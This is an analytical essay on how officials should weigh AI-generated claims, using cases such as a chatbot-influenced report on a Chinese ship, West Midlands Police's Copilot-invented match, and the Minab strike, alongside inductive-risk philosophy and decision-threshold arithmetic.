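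All four sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters for the Pacific responded to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake a hallucination, but the chatbot may have misread an ambiguous entry in a real document. Comparing the report with the manifest would expose an invented item, but a second reader could misread an ambiguous entry in the same way.

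The analyst could see that the claim was a chatbot's answer to a question, but a commander who received the finished report saw it in the usual format. That format used to be some evidence of quality because it took time and training to produce. Suppose 90 per cent of properly checked reports follow it and 10 per cent of unchecked ones do. Seeing the format then multiplies by nine the odds that the report was properly checked. Once a chatbot can put any text into the format in seconds, unchecked reports follow it as often as checked ones, so the format is no longer evidence of checking.

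Combining the sources could also make the conclusion look better supported than it was. A reader told that it drew on a manifest, public information and intercepted signals might assume that all three supported it, when perhaps none of them mentioned nuclear components and the chatbot inferred them from a vague description of machinery and the name of a company. To check, the reader would need to see which source supported each part of the conclusion.

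Sending up aircraft because of the report may have been justified. If the ship had been carrying nuclear components, discarding the report because a chatbot had helped to write it would have been a serious error. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so aircraft can follow it while somebody reads the manifest. The mistake was waiting to read the manifest until the boarding party was getting ready.

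The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but CNN found, as Schuler reports, that the military and intelligence agencies share no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, though this, like the count of wrongful arrests over face matches, does not give an error rate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Some of those barriers may well waste time, but requiring somebody to read the underlying intelligence before a boarding is worth the delay.

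### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made a similar mistake with a much more ordinary tool. The English football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group recommended that Maccabi's supporters get no tickets. The force had told the group it preferred this option.

The decision drew strong public criticism, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. In their report of 24 October, the police claimed that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, traces the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.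 The member of the force who told the inspectors about the search called the error "an AI hallucination".

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, he told MPs that the match had come from a Google search. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he then admitted in a letter to the committee that Copilot was the source. According to The Spectator, he wrote that colleagues had advised him it was a Google search and that his belief was "honestly held". If his account is true, the head of the force still did not know where a sentence in its own report had come from more than two months after officers wrote it, even when MPs questioned him.

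Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the West Ham match. The other seven concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Five of those seven show how far the report departed from the evidence.

| Police report of 24 October | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed | 1,200 according to Dutch commanders, and about 2,000 in the force's own records |
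| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| Fans tore down Palestine flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| Several police officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |

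People can lose track of a claim's source without using AI. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that they understood 5,000 officers had policed an Israeli national team match in Paris. At some point between that conversation and the report, the figure seems to have been misattributed to Amsterdam. Nobody recorded the video meeting, and the West Midlands officer who attended it threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email, so the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

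AI may have contributed to more of the errors than Cooke knew in January. The Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February, after the affair had forced Guildford out. According to LBC, the committee found that some of the claims the force repeated to officials and MPs came from a Copilot query. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) also reports that the inaccurate evidence from Copilot went beyond the West Ham match. A member of the advisory group who read the report in October could not tell which sentences came from Copilot, which from Dutch officials and which from someone's memory of a video call.

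Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessments. The errors fit this conclusion, since all seven mistakes about Amsterdam made the disorder or the visiting fans look worse. If each mistake had been equally likely to favour the fans or count against them, all seven would have counted against them less than 1 per cent of the time. This is only a rough check, because several of the errors may share a cause. Confirmation bias also helps to explain why nobody looked up a match that anyone could have checked against a fixture list, since people seldom check claims that support their case.

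It is less clear how much the invented match contributed to the ban. Cooke found that the advisory group made its decision on 16 October, and that the police's oral briefing that day did not include the errors that first appeared in the later report. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the 24 October document "underpinned" the decision. Cooke's account is more convincing on the order of events because his inspectors watched recordings of the meetings. However, he thought the commanders would already have had the inaccuracies in mind. The group's chair also planned to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the false match became part of the case for keeping the ban.

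The force might have justified some restrictions with accurate evidence. Cooke accepted that there had been significant disorder in Amsterdam and that the match in Birmingham was high-risk, and he found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation. But the advisory group could not weigh the real evidence because the force had mixed it with errors. The force had also spoken only to the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other European countries.

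Existing checks might have caught the mistakes. Some of the material in the report never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing it. Westminster Brief reports that one MP told the Commons the force had not yet authorised the use of AI. Staff who use an unauthorised tool have a reason to leave it out of the record, though nobody has shown that this happened here. It would be safer to let staff use an approved tool and require them to note each claim they took from it.

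In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC sees an indication that the staff member, Guildford and one senior officer may have committed gross misconduct, but it has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The investigation rightly includes people senior to the staff member. Guildford is under investigation because he may not have scrutinised such an influential document enough.

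Lawyers have less excuse for such mistakes, because a legal citation gives the name of a case, and usually the year and the court, so that a reader can find the judgment. In *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025, the High Court in London warned lawyers who use AI for research that they must check the results against authoritative sources. Yet in *R (LYC) v DPP*, in October 2026, it emerged that an English prosecutor had relied on a case that does not exist. Unlike the commander's report in the ship case, which hid its source, the prosecutor's argument gave a reference that looked complete, so only somebody who tried to open the judgment would have discovered the problem.

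### Why repetition is not corroboration

The false claims about Amsterdam first appeared in a police commander's letter on 10 October, and again in the report two weeks later. One officer told the inspectors that the force had also drawn its main messages to the media from the report. A councillor who came across the same claim in a letter, a report and a news interview might have thought that three sources confirmed it, although all three came from the same police force.

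For example, suppose 1 in 100 ships on a certain route carries weapons components, so the odds that a particular ship does are 1 to 99. An intelligence source reports components on 80 per cent of the ships that carry them and on 4 per cent of those that don't. Since 80 is 20 times 4, a report multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 per cent.

If a second, equally good source independently reports the same thing, the odds are multiplied by 20 again, to 400 to 99, which is a probability of about 80 per cent. But if the second report is a copy of the first, it would exist whether or not the ship was carrying components, so the probability stays at 17 per cent. An official who mistook three copies of one report for three independent reports would put the probability at nearly 99 per cent.

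The official often does not know whether a second report is a copy of the first. Even a small chance that it is greatly weakens the second report as confirmation, because a copy would almost always repeat an error in the first, while an independent source would rarely make the same error.

| Second report | Probability that the ship carries components |
|---|---|
| Certainly a copy | 17% |
| Even chance of being a copy | 26% |
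| 1 in 10 chance of being a copy | 55% |
| Certainly independent | 80% |

An official can therefore gain more by finding out where the second report came from than by asking for a third. If an analyst rules out a 1 in 10 chance of copying, the probability rises from 55 to 80 per cent without any new information about the ship.

A supervisor's approval can add some support only if the supervisor would have rejected a false report. Suppose a supervisor checks the original documents and approves 95 per cent of true reports and 25 per cent of false ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a report is true by 3.8, raising the probability from 17 to 43 per cent. Approval from a supervisor who approves everything adds no support, even if five such supervisors approve the report in turn.

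The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that, before the Iraq war, US defence intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons facilities from a single informant, code-named Curveball. He had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also labelled another informant a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to recall his reporting or attach a warning to it. His reporting still went into that October's national intelligence estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.

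Chatbots make it easier to copy a mistake by accident. An analyst who asks the same model a question twice may get two differently worded answers with the same mistake in them. If the mistake came from a faulty document, asking another company's model helps only if that model does not rely on the same document. A chatbot that searches the web could also find a news story based on an official's earlier statement, which may have come from a chatbot. The official would see a link to a respectable newspaper and might reasonably take it for outside confirmation.

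To corroborate a claim, an official needs a source that could have contradicted it. For the West Ham match, checking the club's fixture list would have been enough. For the ship, analysts could have looked for port records or photographs of the loading, neither of which depends on the chatbot's reading of the manifest. The report should also identify the document behind each important claim and any AI tool that produced or rewrote it. If the claim turns out to be false, the organisation can find and correct every report that used it.

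### The school in Minab

A well-sourced claim can still be wrong by the time someone acts on it. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The targeting process reportedly relied on an outdated database entry. An analyst had made a note, but in a system not connected to the database.

Other safeguards were weak. The military was selecting targets very quickly, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Maven, targeting software made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources so that military staff can identify and manage targets on one screen. Some users reportedly expected it to flag outdated records.

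A database can become less accurate without anyone making a new mistake. Suppose analysts correctly list 1,000 military sites, and 1 per cent of those still in military use pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a check, each entry would still have about a 90 per cent chance of being right, but about 96 of the sites would no longer be military.

Users who expect a warning can easily take its absence as evidence that an entry is current. If a tool caught nine in ten of those 96 stale entries, about 1 per cent of the entries without a warning would be stale. If the tool did not check dates at all, nearly 10 per cent would be. An entry without a warning would look the same in either case, so users need to know what a tool checks for before they can infer anything from the absence of a warning.

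Speed makes this worse because people have to check each target. Ten people working 12 hours can spend about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If the office cuts eight of them, the remaining two have less than a minute and a half for each. Software that finds targets faster adds to their workload unless it also speeds up verification or the military hires more checkers.

The analyst's note is perhaps the most troubling part of the case. What an employee writes down protects nobody unless it reaches the person about to act, even though people tend to say that the organisation "knew" it. Moving the note into the right system would have been a small technical task. Since this wasn't done, a targeting officer could have found the note only by knowing that the other system existed and thinking to search it.

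In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such strikes still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

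### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

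The Protocol also requires planners who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and, under Article 52, that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not being used for military action. The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

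An outdated record can defeat the presumption that a site is civilian when there is doubt, even if nobody decides to ignore that presumption. If an entry describes a site as a military building and gives no sign of its age, the officer reading it has no doubt, so nothing prompts them to ask whether the site might be civilian. The presumption only helps if officers must first verify the information, including how old it is. An entry that nobody has checked for ten years should count as a reason for doubt.

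How much checking is feasible depends partly on the target. A commander who sees a missile launcher preparing to fire may have only minutes to act, and the people it is aimed at could die if the commander waits. Buildings don't move, so planners can usually check a recent satellite image and other databases before approving a strike. They can also check many fixed sites before a war begins. The pace of a campaign is a weaker excuse for skipping these checks when commanders set that pace and could have postponed strikes on unverified buildings.

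Feasibility also depends on staff and equipment, so the cuts to the civilian-harm teams raise a difficult legal issue. An officer on duty can use only the people and systems available that day. If feasibility were judged on that basis alone, a military could reduce its duty to verify by dismissing the people who verify targets. It is more sensible to also ask what was feasible for the campaign's planners, since they decided how many targets to strike and how many people would check them.

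A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the Minab strike was reckless. Recklessness is more serious than negligence because it usually means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, rather than failing to notice the risk. The distinction matters for criminal responsibility because the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol treats recklessness as enough for a "wilful" attack on civilians but excludes ordinary negligence. However, fact-finding missions normally need only reasonable grounds for their conclusions, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

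### AI's part in the strike

Pentagon investigators reportedly found that overreliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike. Palantir rejects that account, and some others blame human failures alone. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the argument for human failure is serious. People let the database entry go out of date, kept the analyst's note in a separate system and cut the teams that might have caught the error. The Belgrade bombing also shows that an old address can lead a military to strike the wrong building even without modern AI.

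The Belgrade case leaves open whether AI made a difference in Minab. That depends on whether planners using the same database without Maven would have had time to look at the site more closely, or would have been less sure that somebody else had checked it. If so, the software contributed to the strike even though it worked as Palantir designed it. If they would have approved the target from the same entry just as quickly, Maven made little difference.

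The two explanations in the dispute are also more compatible than they seem, because overreliance is itself a human failure. Officers who wrongly expect a tool to detect outdated records have misunderstood it. Responsibility for that misunderstanding could lie with the officers, the commanders who trained them or a company that gave them the wrong impression. Whether the officers' ignorance excuses them is a further question.

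The choice of explanation affects what the military should fix. Removing Maven would leave the old entry in the database and the note in a separate system. Updating the database would remove that error, but users would still trust the software to catch the next one. Software could also do some of the missing work by comparing the date of every entry with the date of the latest satellite image and holding back any target that nobody has checked recently. It can do this for thousands of sites in less time than an officer takes to read one file.

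## How much certainty an action requires

An official who has read an output correctly and traced its source still has to decide whether the claim is probable enough to act on. A 70 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons components may be ample reason to send an aircraft to follow it, but far too little to justify boarding it by force. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated a similar question, whether anyone can call evidence "sufficient" without making a moral judgement about the harm a mistake would do.

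### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can. His argument has five steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one always carries some chance of error.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
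4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their job.

Rudner wrote that people want a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Others had already argued that values affect which topics scientists choose and that scientists have personal biases. Their opponents replied that scientists choose a topic before the research begins, and that bias is a flaw in the research. Rudner's argument is harder to dismiss, because even a perfectly unbiased scientist would have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

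A benefits investigator who writes "this household has hidden income" in a file has accepted a hypothesis. If her tool estimated the chance at 85 per cent, she has treated 85 per cent as enough, whether or not she considered how the claim could harm an honest family.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. Suppose tests make it 99 per cent probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That might be enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. If a scientist accepts the batch, the standard is too low for the children, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet has to throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave each user to decide what to do.

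Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. In government, part of the difficulty is that someone has to stop analysing and write something down. Under the American intelligence rules, an analyst whose estimate is close to 80 per cent must choose between "likely" and "very likely", and a minister may act on one but not the other. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers on similar pragmatic grounds.

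Douglas (2000) gave a more damaging answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argued that scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In the third review, which the paper industry had requested, seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

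A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead regulators to allow too much dioxin, while calling them all cancerous will make dioxin look worse than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce bias, but the livers of rats on the two higher doses were visibly damaged, so the pathologists could recognise them.

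The study's size involved a similar choice. With 50 female rats at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent would cause, on average, half an extra case. Nobody could detect that, though the same increase across a country would be a disaster. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million. Where scientists assumed that low doses did no harm, governments set limits roughly 100 times as lax as those based on the opposite assumption.

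An official who receives only the final risk estimate cannot undo these choices. For Douglas, the harm an error would do can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it.

### Value choices inside AI tools

Jeffrey's division of labour would suit AI well if developers supplied calibrated probabilities and officials supplied the values. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that this division fails for systems that sort cases into two classes, because building them requires developers to decide how bad each kind of error is.

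Suppose a developer has 100 past benefits files that look alike to the model, and 20 of them involve hidden income. Flagging all 100 produces 80 false alarms, while flagging none misses 20 cases. If the developer counts both errors equally, the model will do best in training by flagging none. If a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, flagging none gives a weighted error of 180 and flagging all gives 80, so the model will flag everyone, even though the evidence about the households is the same.

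The weighting can also distort scores. With a standard training method, counting missed cases nine times as heavily would lead a model to score these files at about 69 per cent, although only 20 per cent of them involve hidden income. An official who set a careful threshold of 60 per cent would then act on households that are probably honest.

Labelling training data raises the same problem that Douglas found in the classification of rat livers. An unexplained deposit may be undeclared wages or a loan from a brother, and somebody has to decide how to label it before the model can learn from it. Developers also choose what the model should predict. VioGén's developers chose any further violence rather than killings.

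Even deciding whether a prediction tool is feasible carries inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge whose results suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. Governments that wrongly accept that conclusion may give up more effective and consistent policies, while those that wrongly believe life outcomes are highly predictable may waste money and harm the people they meant to help.

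Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues that some philosophers move too quickly from the fact that data never settle which model is right to the claim that algorithms must contain social values. Developers often have good reasons for a design choice that concern only accuracy. But Sterkenburg agrees that value judgements enter once people put those reasons into practice.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful for choices that developers can leave to the agency. Developers can report calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags and let the agency set the threshold. They can't hand over thousands of labelling decisions this way, but they can record the rule they used for doubtful cases and test how much the scores change under a different rule.

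### Deriving the threshold

Let W be the cost of acting when the claim is false, M the cost of failing to act when it is true, and p the probability that it is true. An official who acts has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × W. An official who does nothing has an expected loss of p × M. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), and therefore

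p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly stopping a family's payments does 90 units of harm and wrongly continuing them does 10, the office should stop them only when the probability of hidden income exceeds 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so harms of 9 and 1 give the same threshold. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His maxim, read as a ratio of 10 to 1, gives a threshold of about 0.91.

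Once the office has decided how bad each error is, the formula also determines which threshold would have been best for the ten households in the benefits example.

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Total loss if W = 90, M = 10 | Total loss if W = 10, M = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 85% | 0 | 3 | 30 | 270 |

The last column would suit an action like a friendly phone call, which does little harm to an honest household and may prevent a large debt. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, the same estimates justify different thresholds for different actions.

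M should measure how much better it is to act than not to act when the claim is true. Stopping payments to a dishonest household still hurts the children who live there. If the claim is true, and continuing the payments does 10 units of harm while stopping them does 4, M is 6 rather than 10, and the threshold rises to 90/96, or about 94 per cent. An agency that ignores the harm of stopping payments will act too readily against people who have done something wrong.

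### The value of checking first

The formula compares only acting and not acting, but an official can often find out more before choosing. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 from acting and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from not acting, so acting is the better option. But a check that always revealed the truth would remove the expected loss of 4.5. It is therefore worth making if it adds a loss of less than 4.5, even though the probability has already passed the threshold.

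| Probability | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from not acting | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

Checking is most useful at the threshold, where the official has the least reason to prefer either option. An office with few investigators should therefore send them to cases near the threshold rather than to those with the highest scores.

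Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a call to an employer confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. If a claim is 95 per cent likely to be true, an office that acts only after a confirmation reduces its expected loss from 4.5 to 1.4, so the call is worth up to 3.1. A weaker check that confirms 60 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones is worth nothing here, because a failure to confirm would lower the probability only to about 93 per cent and the office would still act. A check has value only if some possible result would change the decision, and many routine reviews would not meet that condition.

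Higher stakes make checking more valuable even when they don't change the threshold. If W were 90,000 and M were 10,000, the threshold would still be 0.9, but a perfect check at 0.95 would be worth 4,500. Schuler reports that one of CNN's sources said the false report about the Chinese ship "almost started a war". Letting nuclear components through could also have been catastrophic, so it isn't obvious that the threshold for boarding should have been extremely high. But with such high stakes on both sides, even a check that took considerable resources was worth making.

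Urgency increases the loss from waiting for a check. Suppose a check takes a day, and a day's delay causes a loss of 6 if the claim is true. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, which is more than the 4.5 the check could save, so the official should act at once. At 0.8, the better immediate option is to do nothing, with an expected loss of 8. Waiting for the check has an expected loss of only 4.8, so the official should still check.

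If there is no time to check, the official has to go back to the threshold, and a probability of 0.8 is too low to act on. Urgency lowers the threshold only if it also makes inaction worse. If M rises from 10 to 30, for example, the threshold falls to 0.75. Officials who say there was no time to check still have to show that the evidence was good enough without a check.

### Smaller and reversible steps

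Jeffrey used the example of a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is probably thick enough. The skater can't adjust the risk to fit that degree of belief, because nobody can fall only part of the way through the ice. Officials usually can adjust the risk. A benefits office, for example, can write to a household or withhold a small part of its payment.

Suppose withholding part of the payment causes a loss of 10 if the household is honest, and leaves a loss of 3 if it isn't. With W at 90 and M at 10, partial withholding is better than doing nothing when the probability that the household is dishonest is above about 59 per cent, and better than stopping the payments when it is below about 96 per cent. At 90 per cent, its expected loss is 3.7, compared with 9 for either of the other options. A good intermediate option therefore raises the threshold for the severe action, in this case from 90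 to about 96 per cent.

A step is reversible only if somebody will reverse it. If a temporary suspension lasts six months because nobody reopens the file, it is no longer a small step, and the office should count the extra harm in W. The harm from small steps also adds up. A tool that triggers a stressful letter to 20,000 honest households has done considerable harm, even if each letter was a reasonable response to the household's score.

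### Moral encroachment

So far, this section has considered only how moral stakes affect what an official should do. On the traditional view in epistemology, what the official should believe depends on the evidence alone. Several philosophers instead defend moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a person needs for a belief to be justified, even before the person acts on it.

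Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. One of her examples is a waiter who relies on statistics about Black diners to conclude that a Black diner tipped badly. Basu thinks the diner has a complaint even if the statistics are accurate and the waiter is polite. Sarah Moss defends the view in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) but explains it differently. She argues that morality often requires people to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistical pattern. While that possibility remains open, the statistics don't give them knowledge about the individual.

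For example, a tool estimates an 85 per cent chance that a mother is hiding income, based on her postcode, job and family size. On the traditional view, a caseworker whose evidence supports 85 per cent may be as justified in believing that she is hiding income as in believing that a parcel will arrive tomorrow when the odds are the same. On Moss's view, the caseworker has to take seriously the possibility that this mother is one of the 15 per cent, which the score does not rule out. A payslip would be different because it is evidence about her in particular.

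The most common objection is that stakes are not evidence. The harm a false accusation would do to the mother doesn't make it less likely that she has hidden income. Defenders can agree that the probability stays at 85 per cent, because their claim is about how much evidence justifies outright belief. Georgi Gardiner argues that moral encroachment isn't needed to explain the troubling cases, since people who judge individuals by their group usually also reason badly about the evidence. Officials who use AI often do reason badly, as their mistakes with base rates show. But Gardiner's argument doesn't explain what would be wrong with Basu's waiter if his statistics and reasoning were both sound.

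Another objection concerns degrees of belief. If encroachment affects only outright belief, an official can avoid it by never believing anything outright and acting instead on an estimate of, say, 85 per cent. But if it also affects degrees of belief, it could require officials to hold estimates that don't match the evidence. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson argue that the main arguments for the stronger kind of encroachment, which holds that beliefs themselves can wrong people, extend to degrees of belief. That would be dangerous in a government office, because an official who lowered an estimate from 92 to 85 per cent on account of high stakes, and then applied a 90 per cent threshold set for the same reason, would count the stakes twice.

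There can also be moral risks on both sides. If a girl reports that her father abused her, believing her too easily may wrong him, but withholding belief may wrong her. Moral encroachment then needs a way to weigh the two wrongs, and the formula at least makes officials weigh them openly.

The view is most persuasive when applied to what officials write down. If an official records "85 per cent, from a score, no documents seen" rather than "The claimant concealed income", the next reader can see where the claim came from and apply a different threshold. Jeffrey advises this, and officials can do it without settling the philosophical dispute.

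### Uncertain probabilities and precaution

The formula needs a probability, and sometimes nobody has a reliable one. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 households a 92 per cent chance of having hidden income, but its test data are so limited that the true share with hidden income could be anywhere from 80 to 97 per cent. If 92 per cent is still the best estimate, each case passes a threshold of 90 per cent. But the office could be wrong about 30 households or about 200, and it won't find out which until it has stopped the payments. It would do better to investigate a random sample of 100 first, since what it learns will apply to the rest. Sullivan argues more generally in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk calls for stronger external validation of a model.

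Some decision rules do not use probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed one such rule, minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With W at 90 and M at 10, an official who applied it directly to the choice between acting and not acting would never act, even at 99.9 per cent certainty. With the two values swapped, the official would always act. In both cases, the AI output would make no difference. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right but did not explain when.

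Precautionary rules usually require officials to guard against a serious harm before the evidence for it is complete. But high-stakes decisions often involve a serious harm on each side. A child protection office could take "when in doubt, protect" to mean removing a child from a dangerous home, or to mean protecting the family from a wrongful removal. Officials still have to choose which harm to guard against. *Practical Values and Uncertainty*, which discusses the regulation of health and environmental risks, argues that regulators have to decide whether too much or too little regulation would be the more acceptable error.

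A fixed rule can still be better than a fresh calculation in each case. Precautionary rules of this kind include the presumption that a school is civilian and a ban on striking targets whose records have not been checked. Such rules make sense where the harm is irreversible, checking is easy and officials under pressure are likely to overestimate their own certainty. All three conditions applied to the school in Minab, which was a fixed building. The rules are harder to justify where waiting is itself deadly, as it may be when a tool has flagged a child as being in immediate danger.

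### Harms without a common scale

Setting W at 90 and M at 10 assumes that a family's lost home and the public's lost money can be measured in the same units. Many people doubt this, especially when the choice is between one person's liberty and another's safety. Some acts are also wrong at any probability, and no value of W properly expresses that.

Officials can often decide without an exact ratio. Suppose the members of a committee agree only that wrongly stopping payments is between 4 and 19 times as bad as wrongly continuing them. The threshold for stopping payments then lies between 80 and 95 per cent certainty. They should all agree to stop payments at 97 per cent and to continue them at 60 per cent, so they need to argue only about the cases in between, where a check is also most useful.

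A single figure for W also may not show who is harmed. The total may be the same whether a tool's 100 mistakes are spread evenly over a city or all occur in one neighbourhood. The second pattern is worse if the same people are repeatedly stopped, questioned or cut off, but the formula doesn't account for this unless somebody raises W for repeated errors.

### Who should set W and M

British police twice changed the threshold for facial recognition matches in 2024 without any public debate. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes how forces use the technology to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024, a National Physical Laboratory review found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National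 Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

The complaint was reasonable to raise. A potential match is only a lead, and showing an officer the wrong photograph does little harm, so the threshold for a lead can be much lower than the threshold for an arrest. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

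But the fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how much the police lost. Of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing a potential match, and the loss depends on how many of those 42 had included the offender. If it was 2, the higher threshold mostly spared officers wasted work, but if it was 20, it let many offenders go unidentified. Nobody knows how many innocent people the police questioned because of a wrong match, either, so the forces could count their lost matches but not the harm to innocent people.

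That harm was also uneven. The technology site DIGIT reports that the system's false positive rates were 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database would return about 550 false results, while the same number of searches for white people would return about 4. The same similarity score is therefore much weaker evidence against a Black suspect than against a white one, and a force could not apply one standard of probability to everyone by using one similarity threshold.

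Few people outside the police could have objected. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

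The rules for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, were no more specific. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* quotes guidance that forces should keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", and reports that the law gives them no direction on the threshold. Each force must therefore choose its own W and M.

Letting agencies choose how much certainty an action requires has some advantages. They know what a wrong lead or a missed offender involves, and they can adjust quickly when a tool changes. But they feel the effects of missed offenders much more than those of wrong leads, since a police force hears about every unsolved robbery but seldom hears from people it questioned for no reason. Developers have less claim to choose, because they neither answer to the public nor see the results, although their default settings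 often determine the required certainty in practice.

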